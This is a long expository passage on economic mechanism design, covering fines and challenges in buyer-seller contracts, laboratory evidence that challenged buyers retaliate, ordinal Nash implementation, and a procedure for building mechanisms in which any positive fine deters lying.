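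They add that this may fail if information is imperfect, the game is repeated or there are fixed costs. Fixed costs can also undermine a small fine. If a court hearing costs 5, nobody will hold one just to collect a fine of 1. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, by Maskin and Tirole (1999), lists the cost of court enforcement among the reasons economists usually give for studying only simple contracts.

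The most extreme threat is to give everyone the worst outcome if there is a dispute. Moore and Repullo's theorem for two agents and Gans and Holden's procedure for ownership disputes both rely on threats of this kind. Such threats suit a designer who knows only rankings, who can use any outcome that every agent ranks last without comparing amounts of money.

But if an outcome is terrible for everyone, the designer probably dislikes it too. When it is time to impose it, all the agents will ask the designer not to, and nobody will have a reason to refuse.

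Thomas Schelling discussed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If a threat is too large to be believable, one can threaten to carry it out only with some probability. Suppose a liar gains $g$ if nothing happens to him and loses $C$, compared with honesty, if the catastrophe occurs. A probability $\pi$ is enough to deter him if

$$\pi C > (1-\pi)\,g, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \pi > \frac{g}{g+C}.$$

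For a gain of 4 and a loss of 96, the probability must be above 4 percent.

The lottery reduces the expected damage, but if the catastrophe is drawn, someone still has to carry it out in full. Schelling therefore stressed threats in which the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. The designer also needs to know $g$ and $C$ to choose the probability, and cannot learn them from rankings. Accidents also cause harm. If one deal in twenty ends in a dispute by accident and the probability is 5 percent, one deal in 400 ends in catastrophe. An agent who loses 96 in a catastrophe therefore loses 0.24 per deal on average. Others may suffer too, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another.

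### What defenders of large fines can reply

A large fine can deter every lie without ever being collected or reviewed by a court, but only if the agents believe it would be imposed and nobody triggers it by mistake or in anger. If the agents expect a court to strike the fine out, they will lie, and the case will come to court.

The buyer and seller could leave deposits with a third party before they trade. The holder could then keep any fine out of the deposit, so the seller would not need to sue a buyer who refuses to pay. Deposits also make it harder for the buyer and seller to cancel the fines, as long as the holder does not take new instructions from them.

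However, a buyer who does not have the money cannot make a large deposit, and depositing money costs interest even if everyone is honest and no fine is imposed. Suppose the values are 14,000 and 10,000, and each party deposits 9,000 for a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, this costs them 900 together, in a deal where 4,000 is at stake.

The fine can also go to a third party, as in Aghion and colleagues' version of the example. This makes the threat more believable, because the third party will want to collect the money from the pair. But it also gives the third party a reason to want challenges to fail.

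That is dangerous if the third party carries messages in private. In an example from Akbarpour and Li, a middleman who passes a seller's price on to a buyer can quote a higher price and pocket the difference without either side noticing. They point out that such cheating is impossible in an auction where bidders announce their bids publicly and at the same time. Reports and challenges in a contract could be public too.

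Most of these remedies work better when the fine is small, because the deposit costs less, the third party has less to gain from a failed challenge, and a court has less reason to see the clause as punishment.

### An experiment with a large fine

In the laboratory, the experimenter can make sure that liars pay the fine, which let Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) study how people behave when the fine is certain in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*. An earlier version, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), describes the main experiment in detail. The participants were University of Melbourne students who played for money.

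In each of ten rounds, a seller met a new buyer and chose how much effort to put into a good. Low effort cost the seller 30 and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer. High effort cost 120 and produced a good worth 260. Both knew the value. The buyer then announced a value $\hat v$ between 100 and 300, in steps of 20, which set the price at

$$p(\hat v) = 70 + 0.75\,(\hat v - 100).$$

The seller could accept this price or challenge. After a challenge, the buyer paid a fine of 250 to an arbitrator and could buy the good at $\hat v + 5$. If he bought it, the seller received the fine as well as the price. If he refused, the arbitrator destroyed the good and the seller also paid 250. The payoffs after high effort, including its cost, were:

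| What happens after high effort | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces 260, no challenge | 70 | 70 |
| Buyer announces 240, no challenge | 85 | 55 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller challenges, buyer buys at 245 | −235 | 375 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −250 | −370 |
| Buyer announces 100, no challenge | 190 | −50 |
| Buyer announces 100, seller challenges, buyer buys at 105 | −95 | 235 |

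If both care only about money, the seller should choose high effort, the buyer should announce 260 and each should earn 70. Without the arbitrator, the buyer would always announce 100 and the seller would choose low effort, leaving the buyer with 50 and the seller with 40. A fine above 85 would have been enough in theory, but Fehr and colleagues chose 250 because the general proofs rely on fines of any size.

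Participants could lose at most the 20 dollars they had earned for turning up and answering a survey. Two lost all of it during the main experiment and its follow-ups and had to leave.

The results were far from the prediction. Sellers chose high effort in 260 of 460 cases. After high effort, fewer than 40 percent of buyers told the truth, and 54 percent told what the paper calls a small lie, understating the value by no more than 60. Sellers challenged only 26 percent of these lies. When challenged, these buyers refused to buy in 35 of 37 cases, although refusing cost them money. On average, a buyer and a seller together earned 7 per round, compared with the 90 they could have expected without the procedure and the 140 that theory predicted with it.

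Experience did not solve the problem. Sellers challenged small lies less and less often over the ten rounds, which made sense because most of them expected the buyer to refuse. Buyers expected small lies to go unchallenged. After high effort, 82 percent of buyers thought a seller would be unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240 or would never do so.

In another ten rounds, either party could dismiss the arbitrator before the seller chose an effort level. In 65 percent of pairs, at least one party did so, usually the buyer. These pairs earned 94.1 on average, compared with 56.4 for pairs that kept the arbitrator.

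### Why buyers refuse

A buyer who has announced 240 and faces a challenge has already lost the fine of 250. He can now buy a good worth 260 for 245, gaining 15, or refuse it. If he refuses, the seller is 745 worse off, because she pays 250 instead of receiving the price of 245 and the fine of 250. A buyer who feels badly treated can therefore hurt the seller a great deal by giving up only 15.

Random mistakes cannot explain so many refusals. In standard models of error, people choose the better option at least half the time, but these buyers almost always chose the worse one. A survey taken two weeks earlier suggests that they refused in order to retaliate. Buyers who scored above the median for wanting to repay unkind acts were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort. Presumably they knew they would refuse if challenged and expected sellers to guess this.

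In the *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), Fehr and colleagues turn this explanation into a model. Each player $i$ maximises

$$\pi_i - \psi_i \lambda_i \pi_j,$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the money that the player and the other party earn. The number $\lambda_i$ measures how aggrieved the player feels. It is 0 if he expects at least what the honest outcome would give him, and 1 if the other party is treating him as badly as possible. The number $\psi_i$ is the most that a fully aggrieved player would pay to take one dollar from the other.

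In this model a challenged liar feels fully aggrieved. He refuses to buy if

$$\psi_B > \frac{v - \hat p}{\hat p + F_B + F_S} = \frac{15}{745} \approx 0.02,$$

where $v$ is the true value, $\hat p$ is the test price, and $F_B$ and $F_S$ are the fines for the buyer and the seller. A buyer therefore refuses if he would pay more than two cents to cost the seller a dollar.

The seller has much more to lose by acting on her anger, because she can still avoid her fine by accepting the lie. If she knows that the buyer will refuse, she challenges an announcement of 240 only if

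$$\psi_S > \frac{p(\hat v) + F_S}{v - p(\hat v) + F_B} = \frac{425}{335} \approx 1.27.$$

She would have to be willing to pay 1.27 dollars to cost the buyer one dollar, which experiments rarely find.

The formula for the buyer shows why a larger fine does not help. If both fines rose to 2,500, he would refuse if he were willing to pay a third of a cent to cost the seller a dollar. It also shows a drawback of allowing many possible reports. The test price must lie between neighbouring values, which are 20 apart here, so a buyer who has told the smallest lie can gain at most 20 by buying. With only two possible values, the designer can give him a stronger reason to buy.

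In *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2014) also found false reports in such games when both sides knew the value, but attributed them to doubts about the other side's rationality rather than to retaliation.

To reduce misunderstandings, Fehr and colleagues gave another 80 students more training. The instructions explained the other side's incentives, and each participant played six practice rounds against a computer programmed to maximize its earnings. Small lies after high effort fell from 54 to 19 percent, and sellers challenged 72 percent of them. Confusion was therefore part of the problem, but not all of it, because buyers still refused in 23 of 42 cases, and pairs earned only 54.5 on average, less than the 90 they could have had without the procedure.

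### A mechanism that makes the seller angry too

Fehr and colleagues then changed the rules so that the seller would also have a grievance when the buyer lied. Both parties now announce a value at the same time. If the values match, they trade at the corresponding price. If the values differ, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. If she challenges, the buyer pays his fine and chooses whether to buy at the test price. Refusal still cancels the trade, but the seller pays no further fine.

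By the time the seller decides whether to challenge, she has already lost her own fine, so she can lose only the sale if the buyer refuses. With the main experiment's prices and a buyer's fine of 250, her threshold for challenging a buyer who will refuse falls from 1.27 to $175/335 \approx 0.52$. The buyer's threshold for refusing rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

This worked much better. After high effort, buyers told the truth in 209 of 277 cases. When buyers understated the value, sellers challenged them in 44 of 47 cases, and buyers bought in 33 of those 44. Adding the intensive training improved the results further. Sellers chose high effort in 366 of 400 cases, and buyers then told the truth 94 percent of the time.

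Costly disputes still occurred. In the sessions without intensive training, the parties disagreed in 64 cases after high effort even though the buyer had not understated the value. Sellers challenged in 32 of these cases, and buyers refused in 31 of those 32.

Simultaneous announcements can also bring back the shared lie. If both parties care only about money, the truth is still the only equilibrium outcome. But Fehr and colleagues construct a case in which the original procedure always leads to the truth, while with simultaneous announcements both parties may announce 240 for a good worth 260. Their case requires a seller who would give up more than about 80 cents to cost the buyer a dollar.

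Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer suggested a more radical solution, choosing rules under which neither party's report can affect the other's payoff, so that retaliation is impossible. However, Fehr and colleagues prove that if no money enters or leaves the deal and truth-telling is optimal, only fixed-price contracts have this property. Such a contract can let one party decide whether to trade, but it cannot make the price depend on the value of the good.

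### What happened when the fine was smaller

If large fines provoke retaliation, smaller ones might provoke less. Fehr and colleagues tested this with a fine of 80, but they also set all the prices 20 lower than in the main experiment. The fair comparison is with their "high-benefits" treatment, which had the same lower prices but kept the original fine of 250. In both treatments, after high effort, an honest buyer earns 90 and the seller earns 50.

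| After high effort | Main experiment | Lower prices, fine 250 | Lower prices, fine 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who told a small lie | 54% | 15% | 10% |
| Small lies that sellers challenged | 37 of 141 | 20 of 30 | 16 of 16 |
| Challenges that buyers refused | 35 of 37 | 16 of 20 | 9 of 16 |

With the smaller fine, sellers challenged every small lie. Buyers refused 64 percent of challenges to small lies, including those after low effort, which is about 15 percentage points lower than with the fine of 250. There were few cases, and the difference is not statistically significant.

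The model suggests that the improvement would be modest. A fine of 80 raises the buyer's threshold for refusing from 0.02 to 0.04, and removing both fines would raise it only to 0.06. Even without a fine, the seller loses a sale at 245 when the buyer refuses, while refusing costs the buyer only 15.

The smaller fine also led more buyers to lie. After high effort, 41 percent of buyers announced 100, the lowest possible value, compared with 1 percent under the larger fine. They expected a challenge and almost always bought when it came. This guaranteed them 75, because they paid a fine of 80 and bought a good worth 260 for 105. An honest buyer got 90 if the seller accepted his report, but lost 80 if she wrongly challenged it and he refused to buy. A buyer therefore did better to lie if he thought the chance of a false challenge was above 9 percent. With a fine of 250, that threshold would have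 been 54 percent.

Fear of false challenges seems to have driven this behaviour. Buyers who thought a false challenge was possible told the maximal lie in 48 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for those who ruled it out. Among buyers who either told the truth or announced 100, those who had turned down a gamble with an even chance of winning 12 dollars or losing 10 lied in 64 of 98 cases, compared with 1 of 13 for those who had accepted it. The fear had some basis, because sellers challenged 3 of the 46 truthful announcements after high effort and 10 of the 23 after low effort.

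The same fear of false challenges seems to have led buyers to overstate the value under the larger fine. After high effort, 38 percent of them did so. In another treatment with the larger fine, Fehr and colleagues made it impossible to challenge a truthful announcement, which no real designer could do because it requires knowing the truth. Buyers stopped overstating the value after high effort, but they still refused 87 percent of the challenges to small lies. Retaliation is therefore a separate problem from the fear of false challenges.

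The maximal lies did less damage than the refusals. A buyer who announced 100 and bought after the challenge paid the seller 185 in total, instead of the honest price of 170. The good was still traded, and the pair earned the full 140. So with a smaller fine, many of the failures cost little. But buyers were still unhappy with the procedure and opted out 64 percent of the time when they had the choice.

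The experiment does not test a very small fine. At these prices, the procedure needs a fine above 65, the difference between the honest price of 170 and the test price of 105 after the lowest announcement. A fine of 80 is only a little above this minimum, but it is still two thirds of the 120 that a buyer could save with an unchallenged maximal lie. The experiment shows that a smaller fine does not by itself stop retaliation in the standard procedure, but it provides no direct evidence about a mechanism designed so that any positive fine is enough.

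## What can be learned from rankings alone

A designer who knows only how the agents rank the outcomes cannot set a fine that is sure to deter a lie, because an agent's gain from lying could exceed any fine the designer picks. In Maskin's fuel example, a fine of 5 will stop Alice from lying to get gas if gas is worth 3 more to her than oil, but not if it is worth 30 more.

The energy authority can still learn from Alice's choices. She ranks oil above coal in state 1 and coal above oil in state 2, so the two fuels form a test pair. If she must pick one and nothing else depends on her choice, she picks oil in state 1 and coal in state 2, however weak her preference. As in the standard procedure, any fine must be the same whichever she picks, and paying it must not change how she ranks the fuels.

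The designer must also assume at least that an agent prefers a smaller fine to a larger one when the outcome is the same. With only this assumption, the designer can predict that an agent choosing between two reports that lead to the same outcome will pick the one with the smaller fine. If the reports lead to different outcomes, the designer cannot tell whether the fine or the outcome matters more to the agent. Most theorems therefore assume that utility is quasilinear, meaning that it equals the value of the outcome plus money, as in the buyer and seller example.

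### Choices between lotteries

Many mechanisms use lotteries, and rankings only sometimes determine how an agent will choose between them. Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, uses the standard criterion. An agent likes lottery $p$ at least as much as lottery $q$ under every set of utility numbers that fits the ranking exactly when

$$\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y) \ \ge \sum_{y \succeq x} q(y) \quad \text{for every outcome } x.$$

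To meet the criterion, lottery $p$ must give, for each outcome $x$, at least as high a chance as the other lottery of an outcome ranked level with $x$ or above it. For example, suppose the first lottery gives an even chance of $a$ or $d$, and the second an even chance of $b$ or $c$. An agent who ranks the outcomes $a, d, b, c$ prefers the first lottery, whatever utilities represent that ranking. If the ranking is $a, b, c, d$, the criterion does not settle which lottery the agent prefers, because the first offers both the best outcome and the worst.

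Carroll uses these lotteries to show that a designer whose goal depends only on rankings may still do better by asking for more than a ranking. Suppose the designer wants the first lottery for an agent with ranking $a, d, b, c$ and the second for one with ranking $b, c, a, d$, and accepts either for $a, b, c, d$. The designer can achieve this by letting the agent choose a lottery. If the designer asks for a ranking instead, the rules must assign one of the lotteries to $a, b, c, d$, and some agents with that ranking will prefer the other lottery and misreport.

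Carroll also shows that asking only for rankings loses nothing if no agent is indifferent between two outcomes and the mechanism must work even when an agent's attitude to lotteries depends on what other agents know. The result requires truthful reporting to be an equilibrium, but allows other equilibria to give the wrong outcome.

A designer can also use lotteries to elicit a strict ranking. For example, the designer can draw two outcomes at random and give the agent whichever one the agent ranked higher. A false report reverses at least one pair, so it can only hurt the agent, whatever the agent's exact utilities are.

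### One mechanism for every set of utility numbers

A designer can find all the equilibria from rankings alone if agents do not randomise and every combination of reports leads to a sure outcome. This is why Maskin's top-or-bottom game for Alice and Bob needed no utility numbers. But agents may play mixed strategies, choosing between reports at random. Each agent then faces lotteries over outcomes, and whether a pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium can depend on their utility numbers.

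Full implementation results that cover mixed strategies often assume that the designer knows each agent's utility function in each state. With finitely many states, the designer then has a finite list of possible utility functions. Matthew Jackson, Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava objected in 1994 that Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima's result on using small fines depended on such a list.

The designer can use the list to find the weakest preference that any agent might have. Suppose a justified challenge gives the challenger a gain of $g$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a loss of 2 with probability $\varepsilon$. The agent expects to gain from challenging if $(1-\varepsilon)g > 2\varepsilon$. If $g$ is at least 0.1 for every function on the list, $\varepsilon = 0.04$ is small enough. But an agent with the same ranking and a gain of only 0.01 would not challenge at that $\varepsilon$,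 and if $g$ can be any positive number, no fixed $\varepsilon$ works for every agent.

Claudio Mezzetti and Ludovic Renou proposed a standard in 2012 that avoids this dependence. Under ordinal Nash implementation, one mechanism must work for every set of utility numbers that fits the rankings. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, two conditions must hold in every state $\theta$ and for all such numbers:

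1. There is an equilibrium without randomisation that gives $f(\theta)$ and requires no payments.
2. Every combination of reports that agents play with positive probability in any equilibrium, mixed or not, also gives $f(\theta)$ and requires no payments.

Mezzetti and Renou's own version is less demanding about the first condition, since the equilibrium may be mixed. It also does without money.

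### Two weaker forms of monotonicity

Maskin monotonicity requires the rule to keep its choice $a$ unless something overtakes $a$ in someone's ranking. Ordinal almost monotonicity, which Remzi Sanver introduced in 2006, also lets the rule change its choice when something that was strictly below $a$ draws level with it. Let $L_i(a,\theta)$ be the outcomes that agent $i$ ranks no higher than $a$ in state $\theta$, and $SL_i(a,\theta)$ those that $i$ ranks strictly lower. With $a = f(\theta)$, the condition is

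$$L_i(a,\theta) \subseteq L_i(a,\theta') \ \text{ and } \ SL_i(a,\theta) \subseteq SL_i(a,\theta') \ \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(\theta') = a.$$

Mezzetti and Renou's set-monotonicity lies between this condition and Maskin's. They state it for rules that may allow several outcomes. If the rule picks a single outcome, set-monotonicity differs from ordinal almost monotonicity only in how it treats an agent who ranks $a$ first in the new state, alone or tied. Under set-monotonicity, such an agent is not a reason to change the choice, even if another outcome has just become tied with $a$.

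Suppose Alice ranks oil above gas and gas above coal in state 1, but is indifferent between oil and gas in state 2. Bob ranks gas first, then oil, then coal in both states. The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, because gas in state 2 gives Bob his first choice without making Alice worse off. This rule violates Maskin monotonicity because the choice changes from oil to gas even though no option moves above oil in either person's ranking. It satisfies ordinal almost monotonicity because gas rises to tie with oil in Alice's ranking. It violates set-monotonicity because oil is still tied for first place in that ranking.

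If nuclear power is also an option, and Alice ranks it first and Bob ranks it last in both states, then oil is no longer Alice's top choice. The rule therefore satisfies set-monotonicity too.

| Rule | Maskin monotonicity | Set-monotonicity | Ordinal almost monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskin's original fuel example | passes | passes | passes |
| Alice's tie, with nuclear power | fails | passes | passes |
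| Alice's tie, without nuclear power | fails | fails | passes |
| Vartiainen's Borda vote | fails | fails | fails |

The difference between the middle two rows comes from what the designer can offer Alice. Suppose the state is 2 but everyone reports state 1, so the authority is about to choose oil. Alice has no reason to object if she can only get gas. If nuclear power is available, the designer can offer her gas with a small chance of nuclear, which she prefers to oil in state 2 whatever her utility numbers. If it isn't, the designer can offer her gas plus a small payment. This is why ordinal almost monotonicity is the relevant condition when money is available.

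The three conditions are equivalent when nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes. In the example of the buyer and the seller, the rule "price equals value" fails all three, including the weaker ones, because no other deal becomes as good as trade at 10 when the value rises.

### An exact condition, with large fines

Chen and colleagues prove that, with lotteries and quasilinear money, a designer can ordinally Nash implement a rule that picks a single sure outcome in each state if and only if the rule satisfies ordinal almost monotonicity.

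The Borda vote illustrates why the condition is necessary. The designer wants $a$ in state $\theta$ and $b$ in state $\varphi$, and only agent 3's ranking differs between the two states. The table gives agent 3's utilities, with two possibilities for state $\varphi$ that both fit the ranking $b, c, e, a, d$.

| Outcome | State θ | State φ, strong preferences | State φ, weak preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
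| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

Suppose first that the designer knows that agent 3 has the strong preferences in state $\varphi$. A lottery with a 40 percent chance of $b$ and a 60 percent chance of $d$ is then worth 0.8 to agent 3 in state $\theta$ and 1.6 in state $\varphi$, while $a$ is worth 1 in both. The lottery therefore gives agent 3 a reason to object to a false report of $\theta$ but not to a true one. With this lottery, the rule meets the conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem on small fines for three or more agents, so arbitrarily small fines are enough.

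With the weak preferences, no such lottery exists. Every outcome is worth at most as much to agent 3 in state $\varphi$ as in state $\theta$, and $a$ is worth exactly the same. Any lottery that is no better than $a$ in state $\theta$ is therefore also no better than $a$ in state $\varphi$, even with a payment added. If the agents play in state $\varphi$ as they would in state $\theta$, nobody gains by deviating, and the result is $a$ instead of $b$. A designer who cannot rule out the weak preferences cannot implement the rule in Nash equilibrium.

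To prove that the condition is sufficient, Chen and colleagues treat every possible set of utility numbers as a separate state. There are then infinitely many states, and the designer cannot prepare challenges that suit the weakest possible preference. Instead, the challenger names an alternative to the prescribed outcome, and the mechanism moves the outcome part of the way towards it. A challenge also triggers a bad lottery with some probability. If $s$ measures how far the alternative is from the prescribed outcome, a justified challenge can be designed to gain at least $ks^2$ and lose at most $Ks^3$, for some positive $k$ and $K$. It pays whenever

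$$s < \frac{k}{K}.$$

A challenger with a weak preference has a small $k$ but can still gain by making a small enough challenge. This answers the objection about a finite list of utility functions.

However, the agents have to report utility numbers as well as rankings. In Alice's case, the payment that comes with gas must be smaller than the gap between her utilities for oil and gas in state 1, as reported by the others. The designer does not need to know this gap in advance, but the truthful equilibrium requires the agents to know each other's utilities.

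The fines in this theorem are large. Chen and colleagues scale utilities so that the value of every outcome, measured in money, lies between 0 and 1. The bad lotteries charge every agent more than the largest possible difference in utility, so the charge must be above 1. This is the bound $F > D$ from the standard procedure. The designer must also know the ceiling of 1, which no one can learn from rankings alone.

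Chen and colleagues prove the theorem on arbitrarily small fines in the same paper, but they do not combine the two results. In the small-fine proof, they choose the probabilities and fines for a finite list of utility functions, while the ordinal proof has to cover infinitely many. A combined theorem may still be possible.

### Jackson's example without money

Without money, even a Maskin monotonic rule can be impossible to implement with a finite mechanism. The standard example, from Jackson (1992), has two agents, four outcomes and two states.

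| Rank | Agent 1, both states | Agent 2, state θ | Agent 2, state θ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | b |
| 2 | b | b | a |
| 3 | c and d | d | c and d |
| 4 | | c | |

The designer wants $a$ in state $\theta$ and $c$ in state $\theta'$. The rule is monotonic because $b$ overtakes $a$ in agent 2's ranking when the state changes from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and $d$ overtakes $c$ when it changes back. The rule is also strange, since both agents rank $c$ last in state $\theta'$.

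Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos (2022), in *Compellingness in Nash Implementation*, work through Jackson's mechanism. Agent 1 picks a row and agent 2 picks a column:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | c | d | d |
| **Centre** | d | a | b |
| **Bottom** | d | b | a |

The mechanism works if the agents do not randomise. In state $\theta$, both cells with $a$ are equilibria because $a$ is everyone's favourite. The cell with $c$ is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 would rather move to $d$. In state $\theta'$, the agents disagree about $a$ and $b$, so in each of the four lower-right cells one of them wants to move. The only equilibrium is the top-left cell, which gives $c$.

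But in state $\theta'$ agent 1 can also toss a coin to choose between centre and bottom, while agent 2 does the same for middle and right. The outcome is then $a$ or $b$ with equal chances. Neither agent can change these chances by favouring one option, and if agent 1 switched to top or agent 2 switched to left, the outcome would be $d$ for certain. This is an equilibrium for all utilities that fit the rankings, and both agents prefer it to $c$.

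No other finite mechanism avoids the problem. In any finite mechanism that gives the right outcome when agents do not randomise, we can cross out each message that leads only to $c$ or $d$ against every message the other agent has left, and repeat until no such message remains. Some messages survive, because the pair that gives $a$ in state $\theta$ always stays. By Nash's theorem, the smaller game has an equilibrium in state $\theta'$, possibly a mixed one. This equilibrium must give $a$ or $b$ with positive probability, since otherwise an agent could gain by switching to a message that sometimes produces one of them. Neither agent gains by switching to a crossed-out message, because it would lead only to $c$ or $d$, which both agents rank last. The bad equilibrium therefore also exists in the full mechanism.

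The argument does not apply to infinite mechanisms, which may have no equilibrium once the messages are restricted. Mezzetti and Renou use an infinite mechanism in their positive result. It includes a contest to name the highest number, like the one in Moore and Repullo's general mechanism.

Chatterji and colleagues extend the example to three agents. For two agents, they propose a weaker standard, under which a finite mechanism may have bad mixed equilibria as long as none is compelling. A mixed equilibrium is compelling if, compared with every equilibrium without randomisation, it is at least as good for both agents and better for at least one. Under certain conditions, this standard can be met without money. Besides strict rankings, the designer then needs to know only the smallest utility difference between any two outcomes. Jackson's rule does not meet even this weaker standard.

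### How very small fines repair it

Adding small fines to Jackson's table would not be enough. If $d$ is much worse than $a$ and $b$ for both agents, they will keep randomising between the cells with $a$ and $b$. Chen and colleagues use a different mechanism, in which each agent reports their own ranking and, separately, the state.

If the agents' reports of the state might differ or someone challenges them, the mechanism runs a lottery with a small probability. The result depends on the agents' reports of their own rankings, which gives them a reason to report those rankings truthfully. Small fines then discourage them from reporting a state that does not match the rankings. The mechanism also splits the decision into many parts, so that a small fine can outweigh an agent's possible gain from any one part. Together, these rules prevent the agents from randomising between states. If both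 reported $\theta$ for certain when the truth was $\theta'$, agent 2 would challenge because it prefers $b$ to $a$ in $\theta'$. If both reported $\theta'$ when the truth was $\theta$, agent 2 would challenge to get $d$ instead of $c$.

With two agents, the designer cannot tell who is lying when their reports differ. In this example, the designer can assign a part of the decision to $c$ whenever the agents disagree on that part. Neither agent can gain by causing a disagreement, because both rank $c$ last in every state, alone or tied with $d$.

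The fines are also why Jackson's impossibility argument no longer applies. Without money, neither agent would ever return to a message that leads only to $c$ or $d$, but an agent may accept a slightly higher chance of $c$ to avoid a fine.

The repair works for any utility numbers because the rankings guarantee everything the proof requires of the outcomes: agent 2 has a sure outcome to use in each challenge, and $c$ is the worst outcome for both agents. But the designer cannot use one mechanism for all utilities, because higher stakes require more parts for a given fine. The designer must therefore still know an upper bound on the stakes.

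The repair also assumes that utility is quasilinear, which Jackson's example does not. Assuming only that agents prefer smaller fines would not be enough. An agent who cares first about the outcome and uses money only to break ties prefers a smaller fine, but would pay any fine for even a slightly higher chance of $a$. Splitting the decision into smaller parts would not help, because no fine could outweigh even the smallest part.

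## Building a two-stage mechanism in which any positive fine is enough

A designer who cannot measure what an agent would gain by lying can try to choose rules under which an exposed liar gains nothing. In the standard procedure, a liar who is challenged pays the fine and gets whichever outcome $z$ he picks in the test. If he likes $z$ no better than the outcome he would have got by telling the truth, any positive fine makes an exposed lie strictly worse for him than telling the truth.

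This follows from rankings alone. Write $\succeq_i$ for "agent $i$ likes at least as much as" and $\succ_i$ for "agent $i$ strictly prefers to", both in the true state $\theta$. Then

$$f(\theta) \succeq_i z \succ_i (z,-F) \quad \text{for every } F > 0.$$

The first comparison is the condition on $z$, and the second requires only that the agent prefer not to pay. Neither involves utility numbers. The argument holds even for an agent who uses money only to break ties.

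If the liar ranks $z$ above $f(\theta)$, the fine must exceed his gain in money terms, which rankings do not reveal.

### The buyer and the seller at half price

Suppose the buyer and the seller want the price to be half the value, so 7 or 5 instead of 14 or 10. They keep the test price of 12 and all the other rules of the standard procedure. The payoffs (buyer first, seller second) are now:

| What happens | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
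|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports 14 | 7, 7 | 3, 7 |
| Buyer reports 10, seller accepts | 9, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Seller challenges, buyer buys at 12 | 2 − F, 12 + F | −2 − F, 12 + F |
| Seller challenges, buyer refuses | −F, −F | −F, −F |

As before, a challenged buyer buys at 12 if the good is worth 14 and refuses if it is worth 10. In the high state, the seller therefore challenges a report of 10, because doing so earns her $12 + F$ instead of 5. The buyer would get 9 if she let the lie pass, but he expects a challenge, which would leave him with $2 - F$, so he tells the truth and gets 7.

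In the low state, the seller would lose a sale at 5 and pay a fine if she challenged a report of 10, so she accepts it. The buyer gets 5 by reporting 10 and 3 by reporting 14, so he again tells the truth.

These choices would be the same for any fine $F$, even zero. They depend only on a few rankings. The buyer always prefers a lower price, and in the high state, but not the low one, he prefers buying at 12 to not buying. The seller prefers a higher price to a lower one and any sale to none. In the high state, the buyer would have the same rankings whether he valued the good at 12.01 or at a million.

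At half price, an honest buyer pays 7, so having to pay 12 after a challenge is itself a punishment. The fine can therefore stay tiny however large the deal is, whereas in the full-price contract it had to exceed 2 and grow with the size of the deal.

The fine matters when $z$ and the truthful outcome tie. Suppose the contract prices are 12 and 8 and the test price is still 12. A buyer with value 14 pays 12 if he is honest, and also pays 12 if he lies and the seller challenges him. Without a fine he risks nothing by lying, and he might get the good for 8 if the seller fails to react. With a fine of even one cent, he is worse off lying than being honest if the seller challenges him.

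More generally, let $v$ be the higher value, $v'$ the lower one and $P$ the contract price when the good is worth $v$. The test price $p$ must satisfy

$$v' < p < v \quad \text{and} \quad p \ge P.$$

The first condition makes the test separate the two states, and the second makes $z$ no better for the buyer than telling the truth. Both can hold whenever $P < v$, meaning that an honest buyer keeps some of the gain from trade. In the laboratory game of Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, a good worth 70 had a test price of 25, which required a fine above 10. At a test price of 40, an exposed liar would have kept 30 before the fine, less than the honest buyer's 35, so in theory any fine would have been enough.

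### What the lower price costs

Charging half the value weakens the seller's incentive to improve the good. If raising its value from 10 to 14 costs her 3, she will do it when the price rises by 4 but not when it rises by 2. The contract with prices of 12 and 8 avoids this problem because its price still rises by 4.

That contract gives the seller 2 less than the full value in both states. The buyer can make up the difference by paying her 2 when they sign, which brings his total payment to 14 or 10. The later fine can then be tiny. The buyer loses the first payment if the deal falls through, so it provides much of the deterrence that the large fine did. Unlike a fine, it doesn't have to be collected, because the seller already has the money. But an honest buyer also loses it if the seller wrongly challenges him, and the designer needs to know both values in money to set the prices.

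Renegotiation can still make the test fail. Suppose again that after a failed challenge the pair split the gain from trade equally, at a price of 7 or 5, and still owe their fines. The half-price contract still works if $F$ is below 2. A buyer who is challenged for lying refuses, then buys at 7, and so pays the honest price plus a fine. The seller still challenges the lie, because she gets $7 - F$ by challenging and only 5 by accepting. But this contract only sets the prices the pair would have agreed on without it. If the contract instead set prices of 12 and 8, the seller would accept a lie, because she would get 8 by accepting it and only $7 - F$ by challenging.

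### A procedure for the designer

The same reasoning works for other rules $f$. Suppose agent $i$ makes the report, agent $j$ checks it, and $i$ might report $\theta'$ when the true state is $\theta$.

1. Find a test pair. Agent $i$ must prefer $y$ to $x$ in state $\theta$ and $x$ to $y$ in state $\theta'$.
2. Compare what follows exposure with the truth. In state $\theta$, agent $i$ must like $y$ no better than $f(\theta)$. If this fails, try another pair.
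3. Give the other agent a reason to challenge. In state $\theta$, agent $j$ must like $y$ at least as much as $f(\theta')$, which is what an unchallenged lie would bring.
4. Deter false challenges. In state $\theta'$, agent $j$ must like $f(\theta')$ at least as much as $x$.
5. Set the fine. The agents pay and receive $F$ as in the standard procedure, and any positive amount breaks the ties that steps 2 to 4 allow.

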